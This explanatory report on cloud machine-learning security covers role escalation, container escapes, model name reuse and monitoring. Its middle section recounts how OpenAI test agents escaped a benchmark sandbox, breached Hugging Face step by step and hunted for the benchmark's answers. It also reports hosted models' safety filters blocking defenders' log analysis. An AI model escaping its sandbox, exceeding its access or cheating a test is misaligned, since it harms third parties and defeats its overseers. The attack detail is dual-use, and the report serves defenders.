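On AWS, Amazon's cloud, a policy lists what an identity may do and to which files or machines. A role is an identity with policies but no password. People and programs that take on a role receive credentials that expire, usually within hours. Google calls a program's identity a service account, and Microsoft calls it a managed identity.

A notebook gets its credentials like this:

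1. A researcher starts the notebook, and the platform assigns a role to its machine.
2. A program on the machine needs the claims letters, so it asks the cloud's metadata service for credentials.
3. The metadata service returns temporary ones for the role. It asks for no password, because it treats being on the machine as proof enough.
4. The program uses the credentials to sign its request to the storage service.

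A malicious package or pickle can also request credentials from the metadata service. Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do after leaving the machine, but an attacker who still has access can request new ones. An outsider may also be able to trick a server into requesting credentials, as in the MLflow attacks of August 2026. A newer version of Amazon's metadata service blocks many of these tricks by requiring an extra request first, but it can't stop code already running on the machine from getting credentials.

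Kubernetes adds its own identities. A container can hold a token that lets it start jobs or read stored passwords within the cluster, and the cloud platform may exchange that token for a cloud role. If the container can reach the metadata service of the machine it runs on, it can also get that machine's role. An administrator who checks only the cloud roles will miss what the container can do inside the cluster.

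### From a notebook to an administrator

The claims team's notebooks run under a role called claims-notebook, which is allowed to start training jobs. Each job also needs a role, so the notebook must have permission to pass one to it, called `iam:PassRole` in AWS. Whoever set up the account didn't know which role the jobs would need, so they let the notebook pass any role in the account. One of those roles is ml-setup, which has administrator rights and was created by a contractor for SageMaker jobs.

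1. An attacker gets into the notebook through a poisoned package and finds the name ml-setup in an old script.
2. They start a training job that runs their own code and choose ml-setup as its role.
3. AWS checks that claims-notebook may start jobs and pass this role, and that ml-setup allows SageMaker to use it. All of this is true, so the job starts.
4. The attacker's code collects the job's credentials, which are an administrator's.
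5. It creates a new administrator account, which still works after the team has removed the package.

The notebook's role had no permission to create accounts, so a reviewer might have rated it harmless. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* describes a similar route through Glue, Amazon's data-processing service, for someone who is allowed to edit jobs and pass them a role.

A narrower permission prevents this:

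```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/claims-training",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"
    }
  }
}
```

The new permission lets the notebook pass only the role claims-training, and only to SageMaker. The team also has to delete the old permission, because AWS combines the permissions from all of an identity's policies. The notebook must also be unable to edit claims-training, or the attacker could give that role more permissions before passing it.

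The attacker can still start a job as claims-training and read the letters, since that is what the role is for. The new policy keeps them from reaching the rest of the account.

### What IBM's testers reached

Hawkins describes tests by IBM's X-Force Red team on MLflow, SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning. All seven scenarios begin with a valid credential, and none requires a software flaw.

| Platform | What the attacker starts with | What they reach |
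|---|---|---|
| MLflow | A data scientist's Azure login, taken from their workstation | An MLflow login left in a notebook |
| MLflow | That MLflow login | Copies of the models |
| SageMaker | A token for the company's code repositories, found on a file share | Commands on a training machine |
| SageMaker | AWS keys from a public GitHub account, with full rights to SageMaker | Root on a notebook's machine |
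| SageMaker | AWS keys from a public GitLab account, with read-only rights to SageMaker and storage | Copies of the models |
| SageMaker | AWS keys with read-only rights to SageMaker and full rights to storage | Commands on the machine that serves the model |
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Commands on the machine that serves the model |

In the scenario with the repository token, the attacker had no AWS rights, so an audit of who may use SageMaker would not have listed them. They changed a file in a training project, and the training environment fetched the new version and ran it. In another scenario, the attacker had full SageMaker rights and used an ordinary feature that runs a script whenever a notebook machine starts. They stopped the notebook, attached their own script and started it again.

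Hawkins doesn't say how many clients the team tested or how often it failed. He recommends giving people a separate account for machine learning work and putting an expiry date on repository tokens. He also supplies log searches, including one for an identity that lists, downloads and replaces models within 24 hours. That search might also flag a researcher who is updating a model, and it could miss an attacker who spreads the steps over two days.

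### Default permissions

Providers usually describe security as a shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, hardware and software of the service, and the customer decides who may use what. Microsoft (2023) warned that customers can grant overly broad permissions, which someone may then abuse to reach other resources. The warning was part of its response to a report from the security company Orca, which Microsoft had judged not to describe a security issue. Managed services make the division of responsibility less clear, because the provider often creates the roles and chooses their permissions.

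SageMaker's quick setup creates a role for notebooks. Palo Alto Networks explains that each workspace and user profile gets its own role to keep them separate. But Aqua Security found that the default role could read and write files in every storage bucket in the account, including buckets used by other services.

Aqua Security put a file named inference.py into a model on Hugging Face. SageMaker ran the file when it loaded the model, even with `trust_remote_code` off, because that setting controls only the transformers library. The code then planted a backdoor in the scripts that Glue kept in its own storage buckets. An attacker could also become an administrator by altering a stored template that describes new cloud resources and waiting for a privileged user to deploy it. The software that starts Ray clusters on AWS also created a role with full access to storage. Aqua Security had received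 no reply from Ray's developers when it published its findings.

Storage was also the weak point in Azure Machine Learning, which kept the scripts that start each step of a training pipeline in a storage account. Orca Security created a user who could read and write only that storage, replaced a script, and waited for the next scheduled job to run it. The machine that ran the job had single sign-on enabled by default, so the script could act as the person who had created the machine. In the test, that person was an Owner of the whole subscription, and the script made the storage-only user an Owner too.

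NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a similar attack on notebooks, which Azure keeps in the same storage account. An attacker can add a hidden step to a colleague's notebook and wait for the colleague to run the whole notebook. NetSPI also found that people with the Reader role could get the storage account's key and use it to change notebooks. Microsoft treated the Reader role's access to the key as a flaw and fixed it.

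*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes an attack on Vertex AI that starts with the Viewer role, which is meant for read-only access. If the project had a Ray cluster, Google's web console gave the viewer a link to a command line with root rights on the cluster's head node. From there, the researchers took the credentials of a service agent, an identity that Google creates so that its services can work in the customer's project. With these credentials they could read and write storage and database tables, but they couldn't change permissions.

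Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that returned the credentials of the machine it ran on. With these credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the project and download private container images belonging to Google, although Google confirmed that the credentials couldn't be used to alter the images in use. The credentials' scope, a separate limit on which services they work with, included Gmail and Google Drive, but this gave no access by itself because the agent's identity had no permissions there.

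| Service | Vendor's view | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Operating as expected | New default roles reach fewer buckets; AWS emailed customers to fix their existing ones |
| Azure pipelines | Intended, since write access to this storage counts as access to the machine | Scheduled jobs use a saved copy of each script; single sign-on is to be off by default in a future version |
| Ray on Vertex AI | Working as intended | Nothing by January 2026, though the product team was considering it |
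| Agent Engine | The same reply to Shparaga and Hasson | Clearer documentation; advice to replace the default identity with the customer's own |

The vendors are partly right, because every attacker here started with a login, write access to storage, or code already running in the account. Microsoft's rule about storage is workable for customers who know it, but it doesn't cover what Orca Security achieved, since access to one machine is much less than ownership of a subscription. Google's position on the Viewer role is the hardest to defend, because a customer who gives a colleague that role has no reason to expect it to include a root command line and a way to change data.

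None of these studies reports that criminals have used the routes, and all of the companies behind the studies sell security services or products. Still, AWS and Microsoft changed their software even though they said it had worked as designed, which suggests that they took the risk seriously.

The claims team should give its notebooks, training jobs and model servers separate roles that it writes itself, and check for default roles created before the fixes. On Azure, it should also turn off single sign-on for these machines. The saved copies protect pipeline scripts, but Orca Security doesn't describe a similar change for notebooks, so the team should still tightly limit write access to the storage account.

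### Containers that reach their host

Roles limit what a program may do through cloud services, but they don't stop it from breaking out of its container into the host machine, which may also run other customers' jobs. Containers on one machine share its kernel, and a container that uses NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) also needs the host's drivers. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the container access to those drivers. The toolkit must run on the host with high privileges while the container is starting, before all the usual restrictions apply, and it handles files that the container's author controls.

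In September 2024 Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked the location of certain files in the container and attached them a moment later. A malicious container could rearrange its folders between the two steps, so that the toolkit attached the host's entire file system instead. The container could only read these files, but they included Docker's control socket, which still accepted commands. Wiz used the socket to take over the host. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases the flaw exposed an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. According to Wiz (2024), AWS confirmed that its Kubernetes service was affected and released a patched system image.

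NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 completed the fix. Another vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, followed in July 2025 with a severity score of 9.0. The toolkit's setup program on the host accepted environment variables from the container's image, one of which could make it load and run the attacker's code as root. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* notes that keeping the host off the internet doesn't help, because the attack arrives inside the image.

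Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists another flaw, published on 1 July 2026, with a severity of 8.5. Like the 2024 flaw, it involves a gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version. Even a provider that installed every patch on the day of its release would have run vulnerable software for most of this period, which is a good reason not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart.

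| Arrangement | What separates two customers | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Restrictions within one shared kernel | Few: they start quickly and share hardware easily |
| Containers in gVisor | A program by Google that handles most of their requests to the kernel | Slower system calls; some software doesn't work |
| Virtual machines | A separate kernel for each customer | Memory for each operating system, slower starts, less sharing of GPUs |
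| Confidential virtual machines | The same, plus memory that the host cannot read | Recent hardware, slower transfers to the GPU, extra checks |

Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. An attacker who escapes from a container is then still inside a virtual machine that holds only one customer's work, and needs another flaw to get out. gVisor is a weaker barrier because the 2024 flaw affected it too, although the last step of the attack needed changes on some versions of Linux.

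The extra cost of using virtual machines instead of containers depends on how busy the GPUs are. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and each of four notebooks uses one for a quarter of the time. In containers, the notebooks might share one GPU for $3 an hour, while four virtual machines with a GPU each would cost $12 an hour. A training job that keeps its GPU busy all day leaves no idle time for other jobs to use, so running it in a virtual machine adds little to its cost.

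Confidential computing protects the customer from the host. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the hardware issues a signed statement of what software has started. The customer should check this statement before sending data. Data is also encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU, so a job that constantly moves data slows down more than one that loads a model once and calculates for hours. The claims team might want this protection for medical histories if it doesn't trust the provider's administrators.

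Neither barrier protects against a stolen role. If a researcher installs a malicious package inside a confidential virtual machine, the package can request the machine's credentials as easily as it could on an ordinary one.

### Names that change hands

An attacker may not need to steal an identity if they can register a name that the platform already trusts. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, such as ExampleLab/letter-writer. If ExampleLab deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model called letter-writer.

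Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, searched the model catalogues of Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Both catalogues still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. Vertex AI showed a green check mark beside these models, meaning Google had verified that they could be deployed. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model that opened a connection to their own server, and deployed it from the catalogue. This gave them access to a container with limited rights on Vertex AI and the rights of the model's server on Azure AI Foundry.

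When an account is deleted, downloads of its models visibly fail until somebody takes the name. Users get no such warning if a company moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name. If an attacker then registers that name, those requests return the attacker's files instead. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, sometimes as the default model.

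Google has scanned its catalogue daily for abandoned models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks those it finds. A daily scan could miss an account that an attacker re-registers within hours of its deletion. Naming an exact revision of the model is safer because the attacker's repository won't contain that revision, so the download fails. The claims team could also keep its own copy of the model in case the original disappears.

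Google's Python library for Vertex AI uploaded models through a storage bucket whose name it built from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google's whole cloud, so an outsider who knew the project ID could create the bucket first. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, found that the library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it.

In Hadad's test, an automatic function detected the victim's upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the file at 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and sent out credentials that gave access to models from other deployments and to the names of the victim's database tables. The attack worked only if the victim hadn't chosen a storage bucket and the default one didn't exist yet.

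Google gave this report its top severity rating within five days. Unlike the user with the Viewer role, Hadad's attacker had no rights in the victim's project, so Google couldn't say the customer had given the attacker access. Google added a random part to the bucket name in March 2026 and a check of the bucket's owner in April. A lockfile created before then may still pin a vulnerable version, so the claims team should move to version 1.148.0 or later and specify its own bucket for uploads.

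## What happened when Hugging Face was breached in July 2026?

Attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, starting with a dataset. They then relied mostly on stolen credentials and excessive permissions to gain write access to some of the company's source code.

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its package proxy. In a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face says it believes the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions.

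Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, some from before the agents reached its systems. The agents spent about two and a half days inside those systems, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). About 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July, based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

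### From a dataset to a production machine

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, programs called workers open it so that the website can show the first rows. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July. The agent confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads, then shared them with other agents.

The next day an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format that lets one file refer to data stored in another. The dataset referred to files on the worker itself. Hugging Face restricted the web addresses that a dataset could point to but did not restrict local files, so the worker opened its own files and returned their contents as rows of data. The contents included the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held passwords and tokens. The agent had not yet run any code on the worker, so a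 scanner that looks for malicious code might have found nothing wrong with the dataset.

Another flaw in the same loading software did let the agents run code. The software treated part of a dataset's configuration as a template, which is text with gaps that a program fills in. The template language could also call Python functions, so an attacker could hide a command in the configuration. Hydra had a similar problem with the names in its configuration files. OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers.

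The agents controlled these workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A script on each worker checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. The agents also used public websites for sharing text and recording web requests. A filter that blocks disreputable websites would not have blocked this traffic, because all these sites have good reputations.

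### From one worker to several clusters

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) follows the credentials through the rest of the attack:

1. An agent on a worker got the host machine's credentials from the cloud's metadata service and used them to log in to the Kubernetes cluster as that machine.
2. It asked the cluster for tokens belonging to a storage driver, the software that attaches disks to containers. The cluster issued them through its normal procedure, and they were valid for 24 hours.
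3. The storage driver was allowed to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent created one with access to the host's entire file system, became root on the host, and spread to eleven machines. Its containers replaced themselves if someone deleted them.
4. It read passwords and keys stored in the cluster. One entry held 136 keys, and another credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared.
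5. The connector's account was in Kubernetes' group of unrestricted administrators, so the agent gained full control of two clusters within one second.

noze attributes the connector's rights to an error made when someone set up the account. Apart from the dataset flaws, the agents rarely needed a software vulnerability in Hugging Face's systems, because the cluster was enforcing permissions that people had given it.

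OpenAI's account of the clusters differs slightly, describing administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a container with full rights over its host in another. According to OpenAI, it took under 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters.

The agents also found the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. A service that receives a token checks the signature and details such as the user's name and the expiry date. With the key, the agents could write their own tokens and sign them correctly. Unlike a stolen token, which eventually expires, a stolen signing key works until every service stops accepting it. Services often keep a copy of the list of valid keys, sometimes for hours, so replacing the key at the source does not lock an attacker out immediately.

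One more key, intended for build automation, let the agents join the company's private network. From there they could reach 181 devices.

### Source code and private data

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a token from an application that could change a few of Hugging Face's internal GitHub repositories. On 13 July they used their access to alter a private repository, propose the change as a draft, and make the build pipeline run code that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change. A rule against malicious edits to build scripts also worked, and trackr.live counts it among the few controls that did during the attack.

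Hugging Face found no altered public models, datasets or packages, and its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. According to noze, the review also found no unauthorised commits or branches. That finding conflicts with OpenAI's description of the altered repository, unless the review covered only what remained after someone had deleted the branch.

The agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. In one case, they used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

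The agents took little, even though they controlled whole clusters and could forge identities. They were looking for test answers, and an attacker who wanted to sell private models or poison popular ones might have done far more damage with the same access.

### The alerts that woke nobody

Hugging Face's security software detected the attack while it was happening. Several tools produced alerts, and a language model sorted them to separate real attacks from routine noise. But the system did not raise the alerts' severity enough to call the staff on duty, and most of the attack took place over a weekend.

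The published summaries differ on what went wrong. According to noze, nothing connected the alerts in time. trackr.live and techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* say the software connected them but did not alert the on-call team. The difference matters to anyone trying to avoid the same mistake, because changing the rules for paging staff is much easier than building software that connects alerts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

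Hugging Face also had earlier warnings. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that the company's defences blocked many server-side request forgery attempts over several days, but nobody acted on them. Security systems often classify blocked attacks as needing no response, which is reasonable for one failed attempt but not when an attacker keeps trying until something works.

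Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, said thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. The last recorded action in the attack was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

### Hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use language models to work out what the agents had done, since reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services. The providers' safety filters blocked the request because it contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

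Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

The agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of the data they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face later recovered by decoding this traffic. A team that relied on the simple search might have left most of the stolen credentials active.

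NVIDIA and other companies cited the refusals as a reason to keep powerful open models available to defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such models could help attackers at least as much in some cases, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The incident shows that a company should test its analysis model on real attack logs before a breach, though it doesn't settle the argument over open models. A hosted model might also work if the company already has special permission to use it for security work.

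Cleaning up was difficult because the agents had left behind benchmark code that looked like real malware. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, as Rob Lee explains in an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The company also replaced its affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs.

OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know at first that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation.

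### What changed after the first disclosure

The disclosure of 16 July was accurate about the general course of the attack, but later accounts corrected or completed several points.

| Subject | First disclosure | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An autonomous agent system running an unknown model | OpenAI's agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
| Way in | Two flaws that ran code | One flaw that exposed files without running code, and one that ran code |
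| Detection | AI-assisted triage flagged the compromise | The alerts did not reach the on-call team in time |
| Customer data | Still under review | Five datasets and some search records |
| Source control | Published software "verified clean" | Still clean, but the agents had gained write access to some internal code |

The correction about the entry point matters most to other defenders. A company that read only the first disclosure might have stopped its datasets from running code but left the file-reading flaw open. Elastic, a security software company, also points out this correction.

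An interim report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave the number of stolen datasets as three and linked them only to CyberGym. Hugging Face's timeline gives five and links them to both benchmarks.

The start date may also need revising. A researcher told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Other researchers who examined the evidence agreed that the activity looked like a search for weaknesses but found no sign of a breach at that time.

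Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* provides a partial outside check. Its researchers had independently recovered 510 files that the agents stored in two public repositories. The files cover less than nine hours of the attack, but they include the period when the agents were expanding their access.

### A new kind of attacker or familiar mistakes?

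Lee argues that defenders face a new kind of attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's report, which he helped write, calls the breach the first publicly documented attack that ran without human direction. He points out that most response plans assume an attacker who stops to think and eventually gets tired of failing. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites an outside investigation's estimate that about 700 agents took part. When one found a useful credential, it could share it with the others.

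Others see the breach as an ordinary break-in that happened quickly. CyberScoop finds no new technique in the attack. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* says that seven of the attack's steps would not have surprised a security tester in 2015. Hugging Face thinks a capable person could have found the same flaws.

The evidence about how the agents got in supports the second view. The dataset flaws were newly discovered but belonged to well-known types, and the agents then advanced mainly through excessive permissions and badly stored keys. An ordinary security review could have found the connector's administrator rights.

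Speed still makes a difference. On 11 July the agents took one recorded action every 11 seconds on average, day and night. A company that left weekend alerts until Monday would have lost its clusters by then. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that such speed makes ordinary weaknesses more harmful to defenders. Nobody has measured how long skilled people would have taken to do the same, so the size of the agents' advantage is unknown. The speed also had a drawback for the agents, because their thousands of failed attempts gave Hugging Face many chances to notice them.

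### Which fixes would have blocked which steps

Hugging Face has closed the dataset flaws, blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, tightened the rules for starting containers, and improved its alerting. The other fixes in the table are based on trackr.live's analysis or on the mistakes themselves.

| Fix | Step it would have blocked | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check local file paths and stop running code from dataset templates | Reading secrets and running code on workers | Undiscovered flaws in the same software |
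| Block the metadata service from containers | Logging in to the cluster as the host machine | Credentials already on the worker |
| Reject containers with full access to their host | Becoming root and spreading to eleven machines | System software that needs an exception |
| Limit the storage driver's rights | Creating containers across the cluster | Other identities with excessive rights |
| Give each cluster its own connector with narrow rights | Taking over several clusters with one credential | The cluster already under attack |
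| Keep the signing key in a service that never releases it | Copying the key and forging tokens elsewhere | Requests for signatures from a hijacked program |
| Use narrow, short-lived network and source-code keys | Joining the private network and changing code for long | Misuse before the keys expire |
| Call the on-call team about connected alerts | Much of the later activity, if someone responded quickly | The initial break-in |

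None of the fixes for stolen identities is enough by itself. One agent logged in to the cluster as a worker's host machine, and the cluster refused its request for stored secrets, but other agents got them. According to OpenAI's report, an agent used a token from a compromised worker to read the connector's credential, so blocking the metadata service might not have protected that credential.

Encrypting the stored secrets wouldn't have protected them either. Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any identity with permission to read it, and the agents had such an identity. To protect a signing key, trackr.live recommends a separate service that checks who each token is for and how long it will last before signing it. The checks are needed because access to a program that can get any token signed is almost as useful to an attacker as the key itself.

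Lee also recommends planting fake credentials, because an agent cannot easily tell them from real ones. A fake key among a worker's environment variables might have revealed the first theft as soon as an agent tried to use it, before any agent had run code on the worker.

If the claims team builds a service that opens files from claimants, it should run that service in a separate account that holds no credentials for its other systems. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the file reader would then get the files being processed, but no credentials for the training cluster or the source code.

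## What can monitoring tools detect, and when are they a weakness themselves?

Hugging Face's security tools detected the July attack while it was happening, but the alerts didn't reach anyone in time. Many teams would have had no alerts, because their monitoring consists of charts of model metrics and spending.

The word "monitoring" refers to three activities. Model-quality monitoring checks whether the model still does its job. It tracks drift, which is a change in the inputs over time, such as a wave of letters about a kind of storm damage the model has rarely seen. It also tracks accuracy, if someone later records the right answers. Operations monitoring measures load, errors, response times and cost. Security monitoring records which programs run, who logs in and which machines exchange data.

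| Attack | Model quality | Operations | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency on the team's processors | Nothing | Higher power use and cost | An unknown program; connections to a mining service |
| Stealing credentials | Nothing | Nothing until the thief runs up a bill | A program reading credential files; logins from new places |
| Copying the weights | Nothing | A large transfer, if the thief hurries | Downloads in the storage log |
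| Altering many training letters | Lower accuracy | Nothing | Writes by an unexpected user, if the storage logs them |
| Adding a backdoor with a rare trigger | Nothing | Nothing, or slower training | Perhaps the break-in, but not the backdoor |

### Stolen computing power and stolen data

Cryptocurrency mining is the easiest of these attacks to detect, because it uses resources that operations tools already measure. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes how Pott's team used counters built into the main processor to recognise mining there with 96% accuracy. The same counters could not reliably reveal mining on a GPU. The team then added the GPU's fan speed, temperature, power use, memory use and utilisation, and detected 99.86% of GPU miners.

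That figure doesn't cover false alarms, which matter because training, like mining, keeps a GPU hot and busy. A simpler check is to compare the readings with the list of scheduled jobs. If a GPU draws full power when no job is scheduled, it should be investigated. The readings should come from the GPU's own driver, since Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle on a cluster where the ShadowRay attackers were mining. A miner hidden inside a real job is harder to spot, because the only sign may be that the job runs slowly.

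Data theft can show up as outbound traffic, but its volume is a poor guide. A thief who copies a 14-gigabyte checkpoint over a week sends only about 23 kilobytes a second, and a stolen password is a few bytes. The destination is often more useful, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their data through ordinary public websites, which a list of suspicious addresses would not have included.

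Someone who steals a key to the team's S3 bucket can download the claims letters straight from Amazon to their own machine, so the traffic never crosses the team's network. Only Amazon's logs can record this, and an administrator must first turn on logging for individual downloads.

### What a sensor on the machine records

A host sensor records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. Linux has long had a built-in audit system for this, auditd, but newer sensors mostly use eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks that each program will finish and won't corrupt memory, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. Falco, an open-source security tool, can collect events this way and compare them with rules, for example to raise an alert when a container that serves a model opens a command line.

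Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured this overhead by running three stress tests with and without eBPF sensors. The type of sensor they recommend increased processor time by 0.9% when a server accepted network connections, 1.1% when it started programs and 7.3% when it created files. The file test wrote 50,000 small files, so the overhead would be much lower for a training job that saves one large checkpoint an hour. Monitoring only the container of interest also reduces the overhead. In the test that started programs, the overhead was 0.45% with this approach, compared with 1.66% for recording everything and discarding the irrelevant events later.

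Sensors can also miss events. Houssel and colleagues tested four systems that link events into a history of which program touched which file. In most tests, these systems lost at least 90% of the events they should have recorded. A fifth system, eAudit, lost none, but it records a plain stream of events and leaves the linking for later. These were stress tests, and the systems would probably lose fewer events on a quiet server. But an empty log from a busy training machine is weak evidence that nothing happened.

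Even when a sensor records an event, the details may be wrong. Many sensors read a file's name from the program's own memory just before the kernel does. A malicious program can change the name between the two reads, so that the log shows a harmless file. Houssel and colleagues found that 30 of the 41 system calls in Falco's attack rules take arguments that a program could change in this way. They recommend sensors that run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments.

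### What cluster and cloud logs add

A host sensor cannot detect what a thief does with a stolen credential on another machine. Kubernetes can keep an audit log of requests to the cluster, such as requests to start a container or read a stored password, and the identity that made each one. Cloud providers keep similar logs of logins, new roles and permission changes.

A central system collects these records and looks for connections between them. Security teams call it a SIEM (security information and event management system). Suppose a researcher on the claims team installs a poisoned package in a notebook:

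1. The host sensor records that a Python program opened a file of cloud credentials and then contacted a new address.
2. Six minutes later, the cloud log shows someone using the notebook's role from outside the company.
3. The Kubernetes log shows the notebook's identity asking for a list of all stored passwords.
4. The central system matches the three records by machine, identity and time, and raises one alert.

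Each record could have an innocent explanation, but together they are hard to explain away. Matching the records works only if the clocks agree and the records identify the container, which may no longer exist when someone investigates. For instance, auditd doesn't record which container an event came from.

Elastic has matched the stages of the Hugging Face breach to detection rules in its own products:

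| Stage of the attack | Where a rule could detect it |
|---|---|
| A dataset worker starts a command line or a download program | Host sensor |
| A program searches environment variables for passwords | Host sensor |
| A stolen identity requests new tokens or reads many stored passwords | Kubernetes audit log |
| Someone creates a container with access to its host's files | Kubernetes audit log |
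| Someone uses a machine's cloud credentials from an unfamiliar network | Cloud audit log |
| A worker contacts a file-sharing site | Host sensor or network records |

Elastic's list is useful for checking which logs a team has turned on, but it doesn't prove that the rules would have stopped the attack. Elastic sells the product and wrote the list after Hugging Face published the details. It also demonstrated its alert-sorting feature on made-up data and gives no false-alarm rates. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage. A rule that triggers only when a worker starts a command line would have missed the first theft, in which the worker's normal loading software read its own files.

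Elastic also advises against exempting whole programs from the rules, even approved programs that cause many false alarms, such as a coding assistant. If an attacker takes over an exempt program, the rules won't flag what the attacker does through it.

### Why research work has no normal day

Detecting unusual behaviour requires a baseline, a description of what is usual. A baseline is easier to define for a payroll server, which does much the same thing every month, than for a research cluster, where people write new programs, install new libraries and move large files at odd hours.

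*Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes* (Wilson, 2020) describes this problem from a cluster administrator's point of view. Users run whatever code they like, and the network traffic varies between programs and even while one program runs. Operators therefore tend to guard the login machines and only lightly monitor the compute machines. They are also reluctant to install anything that slows research by even 1% or 2%.

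Wilson ran a series of stealthy attacks on eight busy machines. His eBPF probes logged every attack and slowed the work by less than 1%, though one set of measurements was inconclusive. He chose the probes knowing which attacks to expect, so the result shows that probes can record expected attacks but doesn't show that they would identify unfamiliar ones.

Misconfigured machines make it harder to establish a baseline of normal traffic. In a study of a cluster at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Wild found that anomalous queries made up about 97% of the cluster's DNS traffic. The malicious torchtriton package of 2022 sent stolen files out in DNS queries, which would have been easy to overlook there. Fixing the faulty settings first would make later anomalies more informative.

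Notebooks are also hard to monitor because they are designed to run arbitrary commands. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) found no security monitoring system designed for Jupyter. Jupyter's logs were mostly meant for finding bugs, and encryption hid commands from network monitors. The paper proposes recording commands inside the Python process that runs them, where they are no longer encrypted, but it doesn't test how many attacks this would detect. An attacker who controls that process could also interfere with the recording.

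The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois has unusually long records, which show just over 200 successful attacks in 24 years. Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2024), in *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure*, report that the centre averaged about 94,000 alerts a day in one month, of which some 80,000 were repeated scans from the internet. If that rate had held for all 24 years, there would have been around four million alerts for each successful attack.

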